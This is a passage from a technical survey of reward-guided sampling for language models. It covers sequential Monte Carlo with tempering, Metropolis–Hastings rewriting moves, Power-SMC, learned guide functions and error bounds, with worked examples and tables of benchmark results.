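Weighting each sample from one stage by exp((λ_k − λ_(k−1))r) turns the set into weighted samples for the next stage. Each increase in λ is small, so the weights at each stage are fairly even.

### Why the samples must change

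Raising the reward strength in short steps does not help if the batch stays the same. An output's stage weights multiply to exp(λr), the weight it would have had in a single step, so the final ESS is the same too.

Resampling between stages does not help either, because it only copies and drops outputs that are already in the batch. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, three stages of strength 1 give the top output about 95% of the places in a large resampled batch, the same share as one step at λ = 3. The weights are equal after the last resampling, but nearly all the outputs are copies of one text.

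Each stage therefore also needs a refresh step that replaces the samples with different ones while preserving their distribution. An algorithm that weights, resamples and refreshes at each stage is an SMC sampler. It can work on complete outputs, unlike the SMC in the first section, which extends partial ones.

### How many stages

Suppose first that refreshing is ideal, so that every stage starts with independent draws from its own target. For normal rewards, tilting shifts the mean but leaves σ unchanged, so with K equal steps the log-weights have a standard deviation of τ/K at every stage. The coverage between neighbouring targets is exp(τ²/K²), so the ESS after each weighting is about 37% of n if K = τ and 78% if K = 2τ. If the sampler resamples at every stage, each stage starts with equal weights, so K of order τ is enough and n does not need to grow with τ.

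Without resampling, a particle's final log-weight is the sum of K independent terms, with a total variance of K × τ²/K² = τ²/K. Keeping this variance near one takes about τ² stages.

For rewards that add up over the text, τ = s√T, so K grows like √T with resampling and like T without it. The table again uses s = 0.2.

| T | τ | Samples needed in one step, exp(KL) | Stages with resampling | Stages without resampling |
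|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 400 | 4 | 3,000 | 4 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 5 × 10^8 | 7 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 7 × 10^86 | 20 | 400 |

If the spread of rewards changes as the reward strength increases, the steps should be longer where the spread is small. The number of stages with resampling is then roughly the integral of the reward's standard deviation over reward strengths from 0 to λ. For rewards within a range of width R, this is at most λR/2. A reward between 0 and 1 with λ = 10 therefore needs at most about five stages, however long the outputs are.

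*On the complexity of standard and waste-free SMC samplers* (Le Fay, Chopin and Vihola, 2026) proves the √d version of this rule for log-concave targets, which have a single peak and light tails. About √d stages suffice in d dimensions. To estimate an average within ε, the sampler needs on the order of √d/(γε²) moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ measures how quickly the moves become independent of their starting point. The paper also shows that only the last stage has to be accurate. If the earlier stages use a fixed, small number of moves, the total falls to order (√d + 1/ε²)/γ.

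The factor 1/γ arises because refreshing in practice is not ideal. Ideal refreshing would draw independent samples from each intermediate target, but anyone who could do that could sample from the final target directly and would not need the stages. A practical refresh is instead a Markov chain move, which changes a sample at random in a way that leaves the current target distribution unchanged.

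### The theorem of Beskos, Crisan and Jasra

Bickel and colleagues conjectured that staging would take too many steps in very large systems. Beskos, Crisan and Jasra (2011) quote this conjecture in *On the Stability of Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in High Dimensions* and show that, for one class of targets, the number of steps only has to grow in proportion to the dimension.

Their target is a product of d identical one-dimensional densities. The intermediate targets are powers of this product, with the exponent rising in d equal steps from a fixed positive value to one. At every stage, each particle makes one move in each coordinate. With n particles, d stages and d coordinates, the total computation is of order nd². As d grows with n fixed, the ESS tends to a random value between 1 and n. This value is the ESS of n weights exp(X_i), where the X_i are independent normal draws with a variance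 that does not depend on d. The error in estimating a quantity that involves only one coordinate is of order 1/√n in any dimension.

This result holds without resampling. Using d stages agrees with the τ² rule, because τ² is proportional to d. Order d is also the threshold, since with d^(1+δ) stages the ESS tends to n if δ is positive and to one if δ is between −1 and 0. Resampling a fixed number of times along the way raises the ESS further.

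The proof relies on strong assumptions about mixing. Within a central region, every move must have at least a fixed chance of landing in a place that does not depend on where it started. Outside that region, the moves must tend back towards it at a geometric rate. The same constants must hold at every stage, and the moves must change smoothly from one stage to the next. Slower mixing increases the variance of the X_i. In the simple calculation above, a correlation of 0.8 between a particle's rewards at successive stages makes the variance of its accumulated log-weight nine times as large, so K must also be nine times as large.

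The coordinates must also be independent, both in the target and in the moves. Beskos and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this for mathematical convenience, since independent coordinates could be sampled separately. They only conjecture that the sampler is stable when moves change all the coordinates at once, with computation of order nd³ for simple random-walk moves.

A companion paper by Beskos, Crisan and colleagues (2011), *Error Bounds and Normalizing Constants for Sequential Monte Carlo in High Dimensions*, applies the same idea to filtering, where new measurements arrive at every time step. If the refresh changes only the current state, n must still grow exponentially with the dimension of the state. If it changes the entire history, the sampler is stable, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of time steps. A text sampler that revises only the latest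 words is analogous to the first case.

Separate peaks in the distribution are a further difficulty. They are likely with text, because a good answer can take several quite different approaches, and small edits rarely lead from one to another. According to Le Fay and colleagues, resampling can move probability between peaks, so the moves need to mix only within each peak, provided that every peak has a non-negligible share of the probability at every stage. This condition can fail when the peaks differ in width. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) cites a proof that some tempering methods then slow down exponentially as the dimension grows.

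The condition can also fail when the reward is pass-or-fail and the pass rate p is low. If no output in a batch passes, all the weights are equal at every stage, so staging doesn't help until a move happens to produce a passing output. Finding one still takes about 1/p attempts unless the failed outputs contain something worth keeping.

### Rewriting part of an output

For text, the natural move is to keep the beginning of an output and have the base model write a new ending. QAlign, introduced in *Sample, Don't Search*, does this as follows.

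1. Choose a position in the current output y uniformly at random.
2. Keep the text before it and draw a new ending from the base model, which gives y′.
3. Accept y′ with probability min(1, exp(λ(r(y′) − r(y))) × |y|/|y′|), where |y| is the length of y in tokens. Otherwise keep y.

This is an example of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which sets the acceptance probability so that the target distribution stays unchanged. The base model's probabilities cancel because the base model generates the proposed ending, so QAlign works with a model that returns only text. The length ratio corrects for any given position being less likely to be chosen in a longer output. QAlign runs one chain at full reward strength, without stages, but the same move could refresh the particles of an SMC sampler.

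Its weakness is that openings rarely change. Suppose that tokens are independent and the reward is additive, with a log-weight spread of s per token. In an output from the tilted distribution, the last m tokens contribute s²m more to the log-weight than base-model tokens do on average. A new ending is therefore worse by s²m on average, and the difference has a variance of 2s²m. Under the normal approximation, the average acceptance probability is

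2Φ(−s√(m/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At s = 0.2, this is 48% for an ending of 25 tokens, 16% for 100 tokens, 0.5% for 400 and about eight in a million for 1,000. Changing the first token of a long output requires a new version of everything after it, and the chain almost never accepts one.

If tokens were independent, a sampler could replace a short block anywhere, much as the moves of Beskos and colleagues change each coordinate separately. In real text, changing the middle also changes the base model's probability for everything after it, so the cancellation fails and the new middle may not fit the old ending.

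A reward model that gives one score to the whole output is easier to handle because the probability of accepting a complete rewrite doesn't depend on the output's length. That probability is 2Φ(−τ/√2), which is 16% at τ = 2 and 3% at τ = 3.

*Sample, Don't Search* notes that shared openings slow the chain's exploration, but QAlign still performed well. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for the task, QAlign, which took the most common answer in the chain as its final answer, raised accuracy on GSM8K by 35% relative to a single output. With general-purpose reward models, it outperformed both best-of-n and majority voting across five benchmarks. Unlike best-of-n, QAlign keeps the same target however much computation it uses.

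*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses similar moves without a reward model. It targets the power distribution, proportional to p(y)^α with α > 1. This is the tilted distribution for the reward log p(y) and λ = α − 1, so it favours outputs that are already likely under the base model. In single attempts at reasoning problems, the method matched and sometimes beat a model trained by reinforcement learning.

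The sampler writes the output in blocks. After each block, it makes several moves, each of which rewrites everything after a random position. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, calculate the cost. When the text is t tokens long, a move rewrites about t/2 of them, so with blocks of B tokens and M moves per block, the total is about

T(1 + M(T/B + 1)/4).

To produce a 2,048-token output in blocks of 64 tokens, with ten moves per block, the sampler generates about 83 times as many tokens as the output contains. The moves must also run one after another, since each starts from the result of the last. Restricting them to the latest block cuts the factor to 6, but the sampler can then no longer revise earlier blocks.

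In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute both the high compute use and the slow mixing to choosing positions at random. The power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens, where the text could continue in several ways. Most positions are nearly deterministic, so the researchers concentrate the moves around the uncertain ones.

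### Retraining between stages

Another way to refresh the samples is to train the model on the selected outputs and draw the next batch from the trained model. The best of n base-model outputs scores below r with probability F(r)^n, where F(r) is the probability that a single output does. If the trained model reproduces the distribution of the selected outputs exactly, the best of n of its own outputs scores below r with probability (F(r)^n)^n, or F(r)^(n²). After k rounds, the exponent is n^k, so the result is equivalent to best-of-n^k sampling from the base model.

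Five rounds at n = 4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024, but they take 20 draws per prompt instead of 1,024. The coverage between one round and the next is only 2.3, compared with 512 between the starting model and the final one.

These rounds also raise a reward strength in stages. The density ratio of best-of-n, nF^(n−1), equals n exp((n − 1) log F), so with continuous rewards, best-of-n is exactly the tilted distribution for the reward log F and λ = n − 1. The five rounds raise this λ from 0 to 3, 15, 63, 255 and finally 1,023.

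Perfect imitation is hard to achieve even once. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), Amini, Vieira and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning outputs gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. They did better by minimising the KL divergence from the trained model to the best-of-n distribution, with F estimated from base-model samples. Their method produced half of the fine-tuned models on the frontier of the trade-off, but applying best-of-n directly still worked best.

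Shortfalls multiply over several rounds. If each round achieves only the effect of best-of-3 instead of best-of-4, five rounds give best-of-243 instead of best-of-1,024. If rewards are normally distributed, this lowers the average gain only from 3.2σ to 2.8σ. Lost variety is more serious. If each round of training loses a fifth of some unusual kind of good answer, after five rounds the model produces that kind only about a third as often as it would with perfect imitation, and if the kind disappears from the training data altogether, it may never return.

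Errors in the reward model also compound across rounds, even when n is small. With n = 4, each round can make an overrated output up to four times as likely. A harmful answer that the base model gives once in a million samples could then appear about once in 1,000 samples after five rounds.

### Power-SMC

Power-SMC, the method of Azizi and colleagues, also targets the power distribution. It applies SMC to partial outputs, without rewriting text or training a model. The intermediate target for the first t tokens is proportional to their base-model probability raised to the power α.

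Let p_t(v) be the base model's probability of token v given the text so far, and suppose the sampler draws the next token from some other distribution q. The particle's weight is then multiplied by

p_t(v)^α / q(v).

The average of this factor under q is Σ_v p_t(v)^α, whichever q the sampler uses. Its variance is zero only if the factor is the same for every token, which requires q to be proportional to p_t(v)^α. Drawing from this q means sampling at temperature 1/α, a standard setting that makes likely tokens even more likely. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among choices of q that depend only on the text so far, only this one removes the variance at each step.

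However, temperature alone does not produce the power distribution. Suppose an answer begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. A has ten equally likely endings, and B has only one. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling chooses A with probability 0.6⁴/(0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or 84%. But each complete answer that starts with A has only a 6% probability, compared with 40% for the one that starts with B, so the power distribution gives B 99.5%.

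The weights correct this at the next step. The weight of each particle that started with A is multiplied by 10 × 0.1⁴ = 0.001, while the weights of those that started with B don't change. About 53 of the 64 particles started with A, so the ESS drops to about 11.

This variation between partial outputs remains at the best temperature. Azizi and colleagues express it through the Rényi entropy of the next token,

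H_α = log(Σ_v p_t(v)^α) / (1 − α),

which is zero when one token is certain and log m when m tokens are equally likely. At temperature 1/α, a particle's log-weight is −(α − 1) times the sum of these entropies over the steps so far. At α = 4, one additional even choice between two tokens divides the weight by eight. Differences in total entropy tend to grow with length, so without resampling the weights of long outputs collapse.

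To delay this, Power-SMC raises the exponent gradually from 1 to α over the first tokens. Each time the exponent rises, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that particle's text so far, raised to the power of the increase. With these factors, the final target is still p(y)^α. Azizi and colleagues tested ramps of different lengths on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 4 and 64 particles.

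| Ramp length in tokens | Accuracy | ESS after 64 tokens | Distinct particles surviving a resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 14.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 75.0% | 19.0 | 12 |
| 100 | 76.2% | 27.5 | 14 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 35.5 | 18 |
| 400 | 75.4% | 48.0 | 21 |

The rise in ESS overstates the benefit. With a ramp of 100 tokens, the exponent has reached only 2.9 after 64 tokens, so the ESS at that point is measured against an easier target. Accuracy rose by at most 2.2 points, or 11 problems. Turning off resampling had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 72.6%.

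The ramp is also only partly a case of staging, because the sampler never revises tokens it has already written. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact weights for a version that uses temperature 1/α from the first token, and the product of a particle's weights in that version is the same with or without a ramp. The ramp can affect only the timing of resampling and which particles survive, which may still matter if a promising solution starts with an uncertain passage.

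Azizi and colleagues used a ramp of 100 tokens for the main comparison. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, with running time relative to ordinary sampling in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Metropolis–Hastings | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% (1.2×) | 70.6% (28.3×) | 71.5% (1.6×) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% (1.0×) | 74.8% (18.2×) | 76.1% (1.5×) |
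| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% (0.9×) | 50.8% (16.1×) | 51.4% (3.1×) |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6% | 74.0% (1.0×) | 76.2% (19.3×) | 77.8% (1.6×) |

Low temperature alone provided 60% to 73% of the improvement for the first three models, with almost no extra computation. Weighting and resampling added another 4 to 9 points. Selecting the most likely of 64 complete outputs scored 67.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and 71.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about five points below Power-SMC. Versions of these two models trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.0% and 78.0%.

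Power-SMC is fast because its 64 particles run in parallel on one graphics processor, not because it computes less. It generates up to 64 times as many tokens as a single output contains. By the formula above, Metropolis–Hastings generates 83 times as many for an output of 2,048 tokens but only about 24 times as many for one of 512. Much of the speed advantage could disappear on a server already busy with other requests.

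High benchmark accuracy does not show that either method samples the power distribution correctly. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Power-SMC scored 87.6% and Metropolis–Hastings 81.5%. Two methods that sample the same distribution correctly should have closer scores, so at least one probably misses the target. Benchmark accuracy also depends only weakly on the number of particles. With a ramp of 400 tokens, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured 74.8% on MATH500 with 8 particles, 75.8% with 32 and 77.2% with 64.

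## Resampling partial outputs during generation

Power-SMC can score partial outputs because the power distribution depends only on the base model's own probabilities. Most reward models score only finished outputs, so SMC with such a model scores partial ones using a guide, a function V that gives each partial output a positive number according to how promising it is. For a finished output y, V(y) must equal exp(λr(y)), the weight of y under the tilted distribution. Different papers call the guide a twist function, a value function or a process reward model.

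### The algorithm

All n particles start as empty texts. A step adds one token, or a longer piece such as a sentence, as follows.

1. Extend: each particle draws its next piece from the base model.
2. Weight: each particle gets the weight V(new text)/V(old text).
3. Resample: the sampler redraws the n particles in proportion to weight and resets the weights to one.

After the last step, the sampler returns one particle, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

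Without resampling, the product of a particle's weights would be exp(λr(y))/V(empty text), because the intermediate scores cancel. This is the ordinary importance weight up to a constant, so the guide affects which partial texts are kept without changing the target distribution.

Suppose the base model writes three words, each good (G) or bad (B) with probability 1/2. The reward is the number of good words and λ = log 3, so each good word triples the final weight. Under the target distribution, each word is good with probability 3/4. Each remaining word multiplies the final weight by 3 or 1, which averages 2, so a sensible guide for a text with g good words so far and m remaining is 3^g × 2^m. Adding a good word multiplies this guide by 1.5, and adding a bad word multiplies it by 0.5. The table shows one possible run with four particles.

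| Step | Texts after extending | Weights | Texts after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G, B, G, B | 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | G, G, G, B |
| 2 | GG, GB, GB, BG | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | GG, GG, GB, BG |
| 3 | GGG, GGB, GBB, BGG | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | – |

The sampler returns GGG or BGG with probability 37.5% each, and GGB or GBB with probability 12.5% each. The returned text averages 2.25 good words, which happens to equal the target's average. The base model averages 1.5.

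The ESS in this run is 3.2 out of 4 at every step, so resampling each time is hardly necessary. Resampling a large batch of equally weighted particles replaces about 37% of them with copies of others, for no benefit. Many samplers therefore let the weights accumulate and resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold, as Chan and colleagues do.

### Why the cost need not be exponential

Weighting complete outputs is impractical when they have 100 words instead of three, because each word multiplies the coverage C by 1.25, bringing it to about 5 × 10^9. The KL divergence is 13.1, and exp(KL) is about 480,000. SMC with resampling starts every step with equal weights, so its ESS stays near 80% of n at any length.

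Each step still adds some error, because chance affects which texts survive. The effect shows up in the estimate of Z. SMC multiplies the average weights of all the steps together, along with V(empty text), and Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that this estimate of Z is unbiased. In the example, a weight depends only on the newest word, so the step averages are independent and each has a relative variance of 0.25/n. The relative variance of the whole estimate is

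(1 + 0.25/n)^100 − 1,

or 0.025 for n = 1,000. With 1,000 complete outputs and no resampling, it is about five million.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in terms of density ratios. If the base model gives two tokens equal probability at each step and the target always takes a particular one, the ratio of target to base probability is 2 at each step but 2^T for a complete text of T tokens. A method that corrects one step at a time can therefore need exponentially less computation than one that corrects only complete texts.

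Resampling partial outputs requires a guide that detects progress early. If the guide's value V stays constant until the output is finished, every weight before the last step equals one, and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) reduces to weighting complete outputs. Even a perfect guide helps little when success depends on one unlikely step. If an answer depends on a single number that the base model gets right once in 10,000 tries, the batch needs roughly 10,000 particles at that step.

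### The ideal guide

The ideal guide is the ideal weight of Hwang and colleagues, the average final weight over the base model's completions,

V*(y_1…y_t) = E_p[exp(λr(y)) | y begins with y_1…y_t].

For the empty text, V* equals Z. At every other point it satisfies a recursion: V* for a text is the average of V* over the next token, drawn from the base model. It follows that the numbers

p(v | text) × V*(text + v)/V*(text)

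add up to one over all tokens v, so they form a probability distribution from which a sampler can draw the next token. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole output makes the intermediate values of V* cancel and leaves p(y) exp(λr(y))/Z, the tilted distribution. A single particle that draws its tokens this way is therefore an exact sample, with no weights and no resampling. In the example, it writes a good word with probability 1/2 × 1.5 = 3/4.

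As with low-temperature sampling, combining prompts one token at a time ignores how the text will continue, so it gives a different distribution from combining them over complete strings. Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for GPT-2, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find completions that suit both. Multiplying the two next-token distributions and renormalising at every step scored "a great guy." above "Carl Sagan.", because generic openings such as "a" are likely under both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of complete strings instead gave scores that had a correlation of 0.96 with those from a prompt asking for a physicist and author, compared with 0.09 for the step-by-step scores.

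A process reward model usually predicts the expected reward or the chance of success, which is not always the same as V*. For a pass-or-fail reward, V* = 1 + (exp(λ) − 1) × P, where P is the probability that the finished output passes. For graded rewards, the average reward does not determine V*. Suppose one partial answer always ends with a reward of 1, and another ends with 0 or 2 equally often. Both average 1, but at λ = 2 their V* values are 7.4 and 27.8, because the tilted distribution puts most of its weight on the best endings. A guide equal to exp(λ × expected reward) would give both the same value and drop the riskier one too often.

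Some particle filters also use the process reward model in a way that changes the target distribution. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a version that multiplies a particle's weight by the new score at each step, without dividing by the old one. The scores therefore accumulate instead of cancelling, and the target becomes the base model's distribution multiplied by every score along the way. A solution that scores 0.9 at each of 20 steps gets a weight of 0.12, even if it is correct.

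### Learning a guide

Since V* can't be computed exactly, people sometimes write a guide by hand. To generate sentences with a required grammatical construction, *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests rewarding partial sentences that already contain words typical of that construction. More often, people train a neural network to approximate V*.

The most direct way to learn V* is regression. The base model generates many outputs, and a network is trained with squared error to predict an output's final weight from its beginning. The average final weight for a given beginning minimises squared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach V*. FUDGE, a variant for pass-or-fail rewards, trains a classifier to predict the outcome. Soft Q-learning instead trains the network so that the value of each partial output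 matches the average value one token later.

Regression on base-model outputs works badly when good outputs are rare. If one output in 100,000 passes, a training set of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the network learns to predict failure everywhere. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) makes this objection for text diffusion models, noting that the learned values can be inaccurate on exactly the outputs that the target distribution favors.

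Contrastive twist learning (Zhao et al., 2024) trains the guide V by comparing two sets of partial texts. One set contains the beginnings of outputs from the target, and the other comes from the current guide's distribution, p × V. Training raises log V on the first set and lowers it on the second, which reduces the KL divergence from the target to the guide's distribution at every length. The method needs samples from the target, which the guide is supposed to help produce. Rejection sampling can provide some if good outputs aren't too rare. Otherwise, SMC uses the current guide to produce candidates and weights them by the true final reward, so the guide and samples improve together.

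SIXO, an earlier method, trains a classifier to tell the beginnings of target outputs from the beginnings of base-model outputs. The ideal classifier's log-odds equal log V* up to a constant.

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods with small models on three tasks: writing toxic stories, writing one-star product reviews, and infilling, where the model writes 15 tokens that lead up to a given ten-token ending. They sampled each token in proportion to p × V and measured the KL divergence from the target distribution to the resulting one. They also included PPO and distributional policy gradient, which train a language model directly without a guide. Distributional policy gradient trains the model to imitate samples from the target.

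| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| SIXO | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

By the exp(KL) rule, about three samples are enough at a divergence of 1.07, but about 7,000 are needed at 8.87. Infilling was much harder for every method, although only there did the researchers train on exact target samples. Ordinary sampling from the base model provides these, because when it writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample for the ending formed by the last ten. Distributional policy gradient used them best. Contrastive learning did better on the other two tasks, where the target samples were only approximate.

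### Drawing better candidates

The sampler does not have to extend its particles with the base model. If it draws the next token v from some other distribution q, called the proposal, the weight becomes

p(v | text)/q(v) × V(text + v)/V(text).

For any guide, this weight has the lowest variance when the proposal is proportional to p(v | text) × V(text + v). The weight is then the same whichever token the sampler draws, as it is with the temperature of 1/α that Azizi and colleagues use for the power distribution. With the ideal guide, the weight is exactly one, so no particle needs correcting.

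This proposal requires V for every possible next token, or about 50,000 values per step. Zhao and colleagues avoid computing each value separately by training a network that outputs the values for all next tokens at once, just as a language model outputs all their probabilities. When each step adds a sentence, there are too many possibilities to list, so the sampler has to draw several candidates from the base model and choose among them.

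In another test by Zhao and colleagues, the target was stories that a classifier considered toxic with more than 99% probability. The base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one, and importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally found none. SMC with the same proposal and a learned guide for resampling reached the target, but only with many particles. Drawing tokens in proportion to p × V gave nearly exact samples with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling then made no visible difference, since the proposal already used all the guide's information.

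According to *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026), a poor guide can move the proposal further from the target than it would be without guidance. The weights still correct for this in principle, but they become more uneven.

The proposal can also be a smaller model. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) samples from a large language model by letting a small one write several tokens for each particle. The large model then weights all the drafts in parallel. With Llama models of 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, this was 5.2 times as fast as ordinary generation, and accuracy stayed within 3% of the large model's. The error of one round is at most of order √(C/n), where C is the coverage between the two models over the drafted tokens. C grows with the length of the draft, so longer drafts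 need more particles. If each token multiplied C by 1.25, C would be about 2.4 for a draft of four tokens and about 36 for a draft of 16.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned proposal to find bad outputs. As training makes a model safer, the model produces fewer examples of what it should avoid. The proposal, trained with a contrastive loss, keeps finding them, and training then lowers their probability.

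### A bound based on average errors

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error of SMC with the base model as the proposal and resampling at every step. They measure it by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the target give to any set of outputs. It is at most

√(C_act/n) × (T + √χ²_1 + … + √χ²_(T−1)).

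C_act is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next step, compared with the base model. It equals the largest possible increase in V* from one step to the next. χ²_t measures the guide's errors on texts of length t. It is the chi-square divergence between the true distribution of the target's partial texts and the one that the guide implies, and it comes to

χ²_t = E[V/V*] × E[V*/V] − 1,

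with both averages taken over the target's partial texts of length t. If the guide is wrong by the same factor for all texts of a given length, χ²_t is zero, since only comparisons between particles matter.

The proof uses the fact that the total variation error is at most half the average relative error of the estimate of Z. Step t contributes an error of at most about √(C_act(1 + χ²)/n), where χ² refers to the texts at the start of the step. Adding these contributions gives the bound.

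In the example with 100 words, C_act is 1.5. With the ideal guide, every χ²_t is zero, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10% takes

n = 1.5 × 100²/0.1² = 1.5 million.

The exact variance of the estimate of Z, given above, shows that about 640 particles are enough, so the bound is more than 2,000 times too high here. Most of the excess arises because the proof adds the errors from each step as if they all had the same sign, which makes n grow like T². When the errors are independent, their variances add, and n grows like T.

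Now suppose the guide overrates by 10% every unfinished text that ends in a good word. Each χ²_t is then 0.0017, and their square roots add up to 4.1. The required n rises only to 1.6 million.

The same guide is a bigger problem for a single particle that draws its words in proportion to p × V. The particle writes 76.7% good words instead of 75%, and nothing corrects the difference. The total variation error is about 16% for 100 words and about 96% for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error in an example of this kind grows at least as fast as ε√T, where ε is the guide's relative error, until it reaches a constant. Weighting and resampling a batch of particles can correct such errors.

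The chi-square divergence is very sensitive to rare, severe errors, as in ordinary importance sampling. If the guide is perfect except that it underrates one in 10,000 of the target's partial texts by a factor of a million, each χ²_t is about 100, and the required n rises to 180 million. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a second bound. For any M ≥ 1, the error is at most T√(M·C_act/n) plus, for each length, the share of the target's partial texts whose probability the guide understates by a factor of M or more. In this example, setting M = 1.01 lowers the required n to 1.9 million but leaves a permanent error of up to 1% from texts the sampler may miss.

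### A bound based on the worst error

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) measure how far the guide is from satisfying the recursion. The Bellman error ε is the smallest number such that, for every partial text, V differs from its average one step later by a factor of at most 1 + ε. Let L be the largest factor by which V can rise or fall in one step. With the base model as the proposal, the total variation error is at most δ if

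n ≥ L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ).

If ε is fixed, this grows exponentially with T, and Zhu and Lu prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. But if ε is at most c/T for some constant c, the exponential factor never exceeds exp(6c), so n grows in proportion to T and the total number of steps in proportion to T². The table gives the required n for T = 100, δ = 0.1 and L = 2, where L is set to its value for the ideal guide in the example.

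| Bellman error ε | Particles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 |
| 0.001 | 58,000 |
| 0.01 | 12 million |
| 0.1 | 10^29 |

For an exact guide, Zhu and Lu's bound is about 50 times lower than that of Golowich and colleagues, though still 50 times higher than the direct calculation. For the guide that overrates good endings by 10%, the Bellman error is 0.1 and L is 2.2, so Zhu and Lu's formula requires 2 × 10^29 particles, compared with 1.6 million under Golowich and colleagues' bound. Zhu and Lu's bound is so much higher here because it covers guides whose errors compound at every step, whereas this guide's error stays within 10% at every length.

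The two bounds also respond differently to a token that ruins an answer. Such a token may lower V by a factor of 1,000, which raises L⁶ to 10^18, but it does not affect C_act, which counts only increases. C_act can still be enormous, because a target may strongly favour a token that the base model almost never writes. Golowich and colleagues consider C_act practically impossible to compute for a language model. In their experiments, the χ² values were far larger than n, yet SMC still used the guide effectively. The bounds are useful for comparing guides and proposals, but not for choosing n.

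### SMC with rejection sampling

Plain SMC makes poor use of a very good guide. With n = 1, the only particle always survives resampling, whatever its weight, so the output is an ordinary base-model sample even if the guide is perfect. Golowich and colleagues show that in some cases plain SMC needs at least order √T particles even with a perfect guide, because a particle's chance of survival depends on which other particles are in the batch.

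The proposed remedy, SMC with rejection sampling, evaluates each candidate separately. The sampler repeats this process until it has n texts for the next step.

1. Pick one of the current particles at random, each with equal probability.
2. Extend it with a draw from the base model.
3. Accept the new text with probability V(new text)/(η × V(old text)). Otherwise, discard it and start again.

The constant η must be at least as large as the biggest one-step increase in V, so that the acceptance probability never exceeds one. With the ideal guide in the example, η is 1.5. The sampler always accepts a good word and accepts a bad one a third of the time, so three quarters of the accepted words are good. A single particle is now an exact sample, and generating it takes 1.5 attempts per word on average.

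The error of this method is at most

(√χ²_1 + … + √χ²_T)/√n.

Unlike the bound for plain SMC, this bound has no separate T and no C_act. For the guide that overrates good endings by 10%, reaching an error of 10% now takes about 1,700 particles instead of 1.6 million. Since η is 1.65 for this guide, the total is about 280,000 draws of a word, compared with 160 million. If every √χ²_t is at most 1/T, a constant number of particles is enough for any length. This bound is also loose, since at n = 1 it gives 4.1, while the actual error is about 0.16.

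Each accepted piece takes about η attempts. If the guide can rise by a factor of 10,000 in one step, the sampler discards nearly everything it draws. For single tokens, the sampler can avoid these rejections by computing V for the whole vocabulary and sampling in proportion to p × V.

Golowich and colleagues also apply rejection to complete runs of plain SMC. Each run produces an estimate of Z. Averaged over many runs, the outputs follow the target exactly if each run is weighted by its estimate. The sampler therefore accepts a run's output with probability proportional to that estimate, up to a cap, and otherwise starts a new run. If the guide is within a constant factor of V* for every partial text, the error falls exponentially as n grows, instead of like 1/√n.

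## What resampling cannot repair

Resampling helps only as far as the guide's scores for unfinished texts predict the final reward. Zhu and Lu prove how much computation a sampler needs, in the worst case, when these scores predict it badly. Their result holds for best-of-n, SMC and any other method that works by extending texts with draws from the base model and reading the guide's scores for the texts it has reached.

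### A hidden branch

If the guide's score can change by a factor of up to L at each step and has no other guaranteed property, then in the worst case any sampler needs on the order of L^(2T/3) steps to reduce the total variation error to one third.

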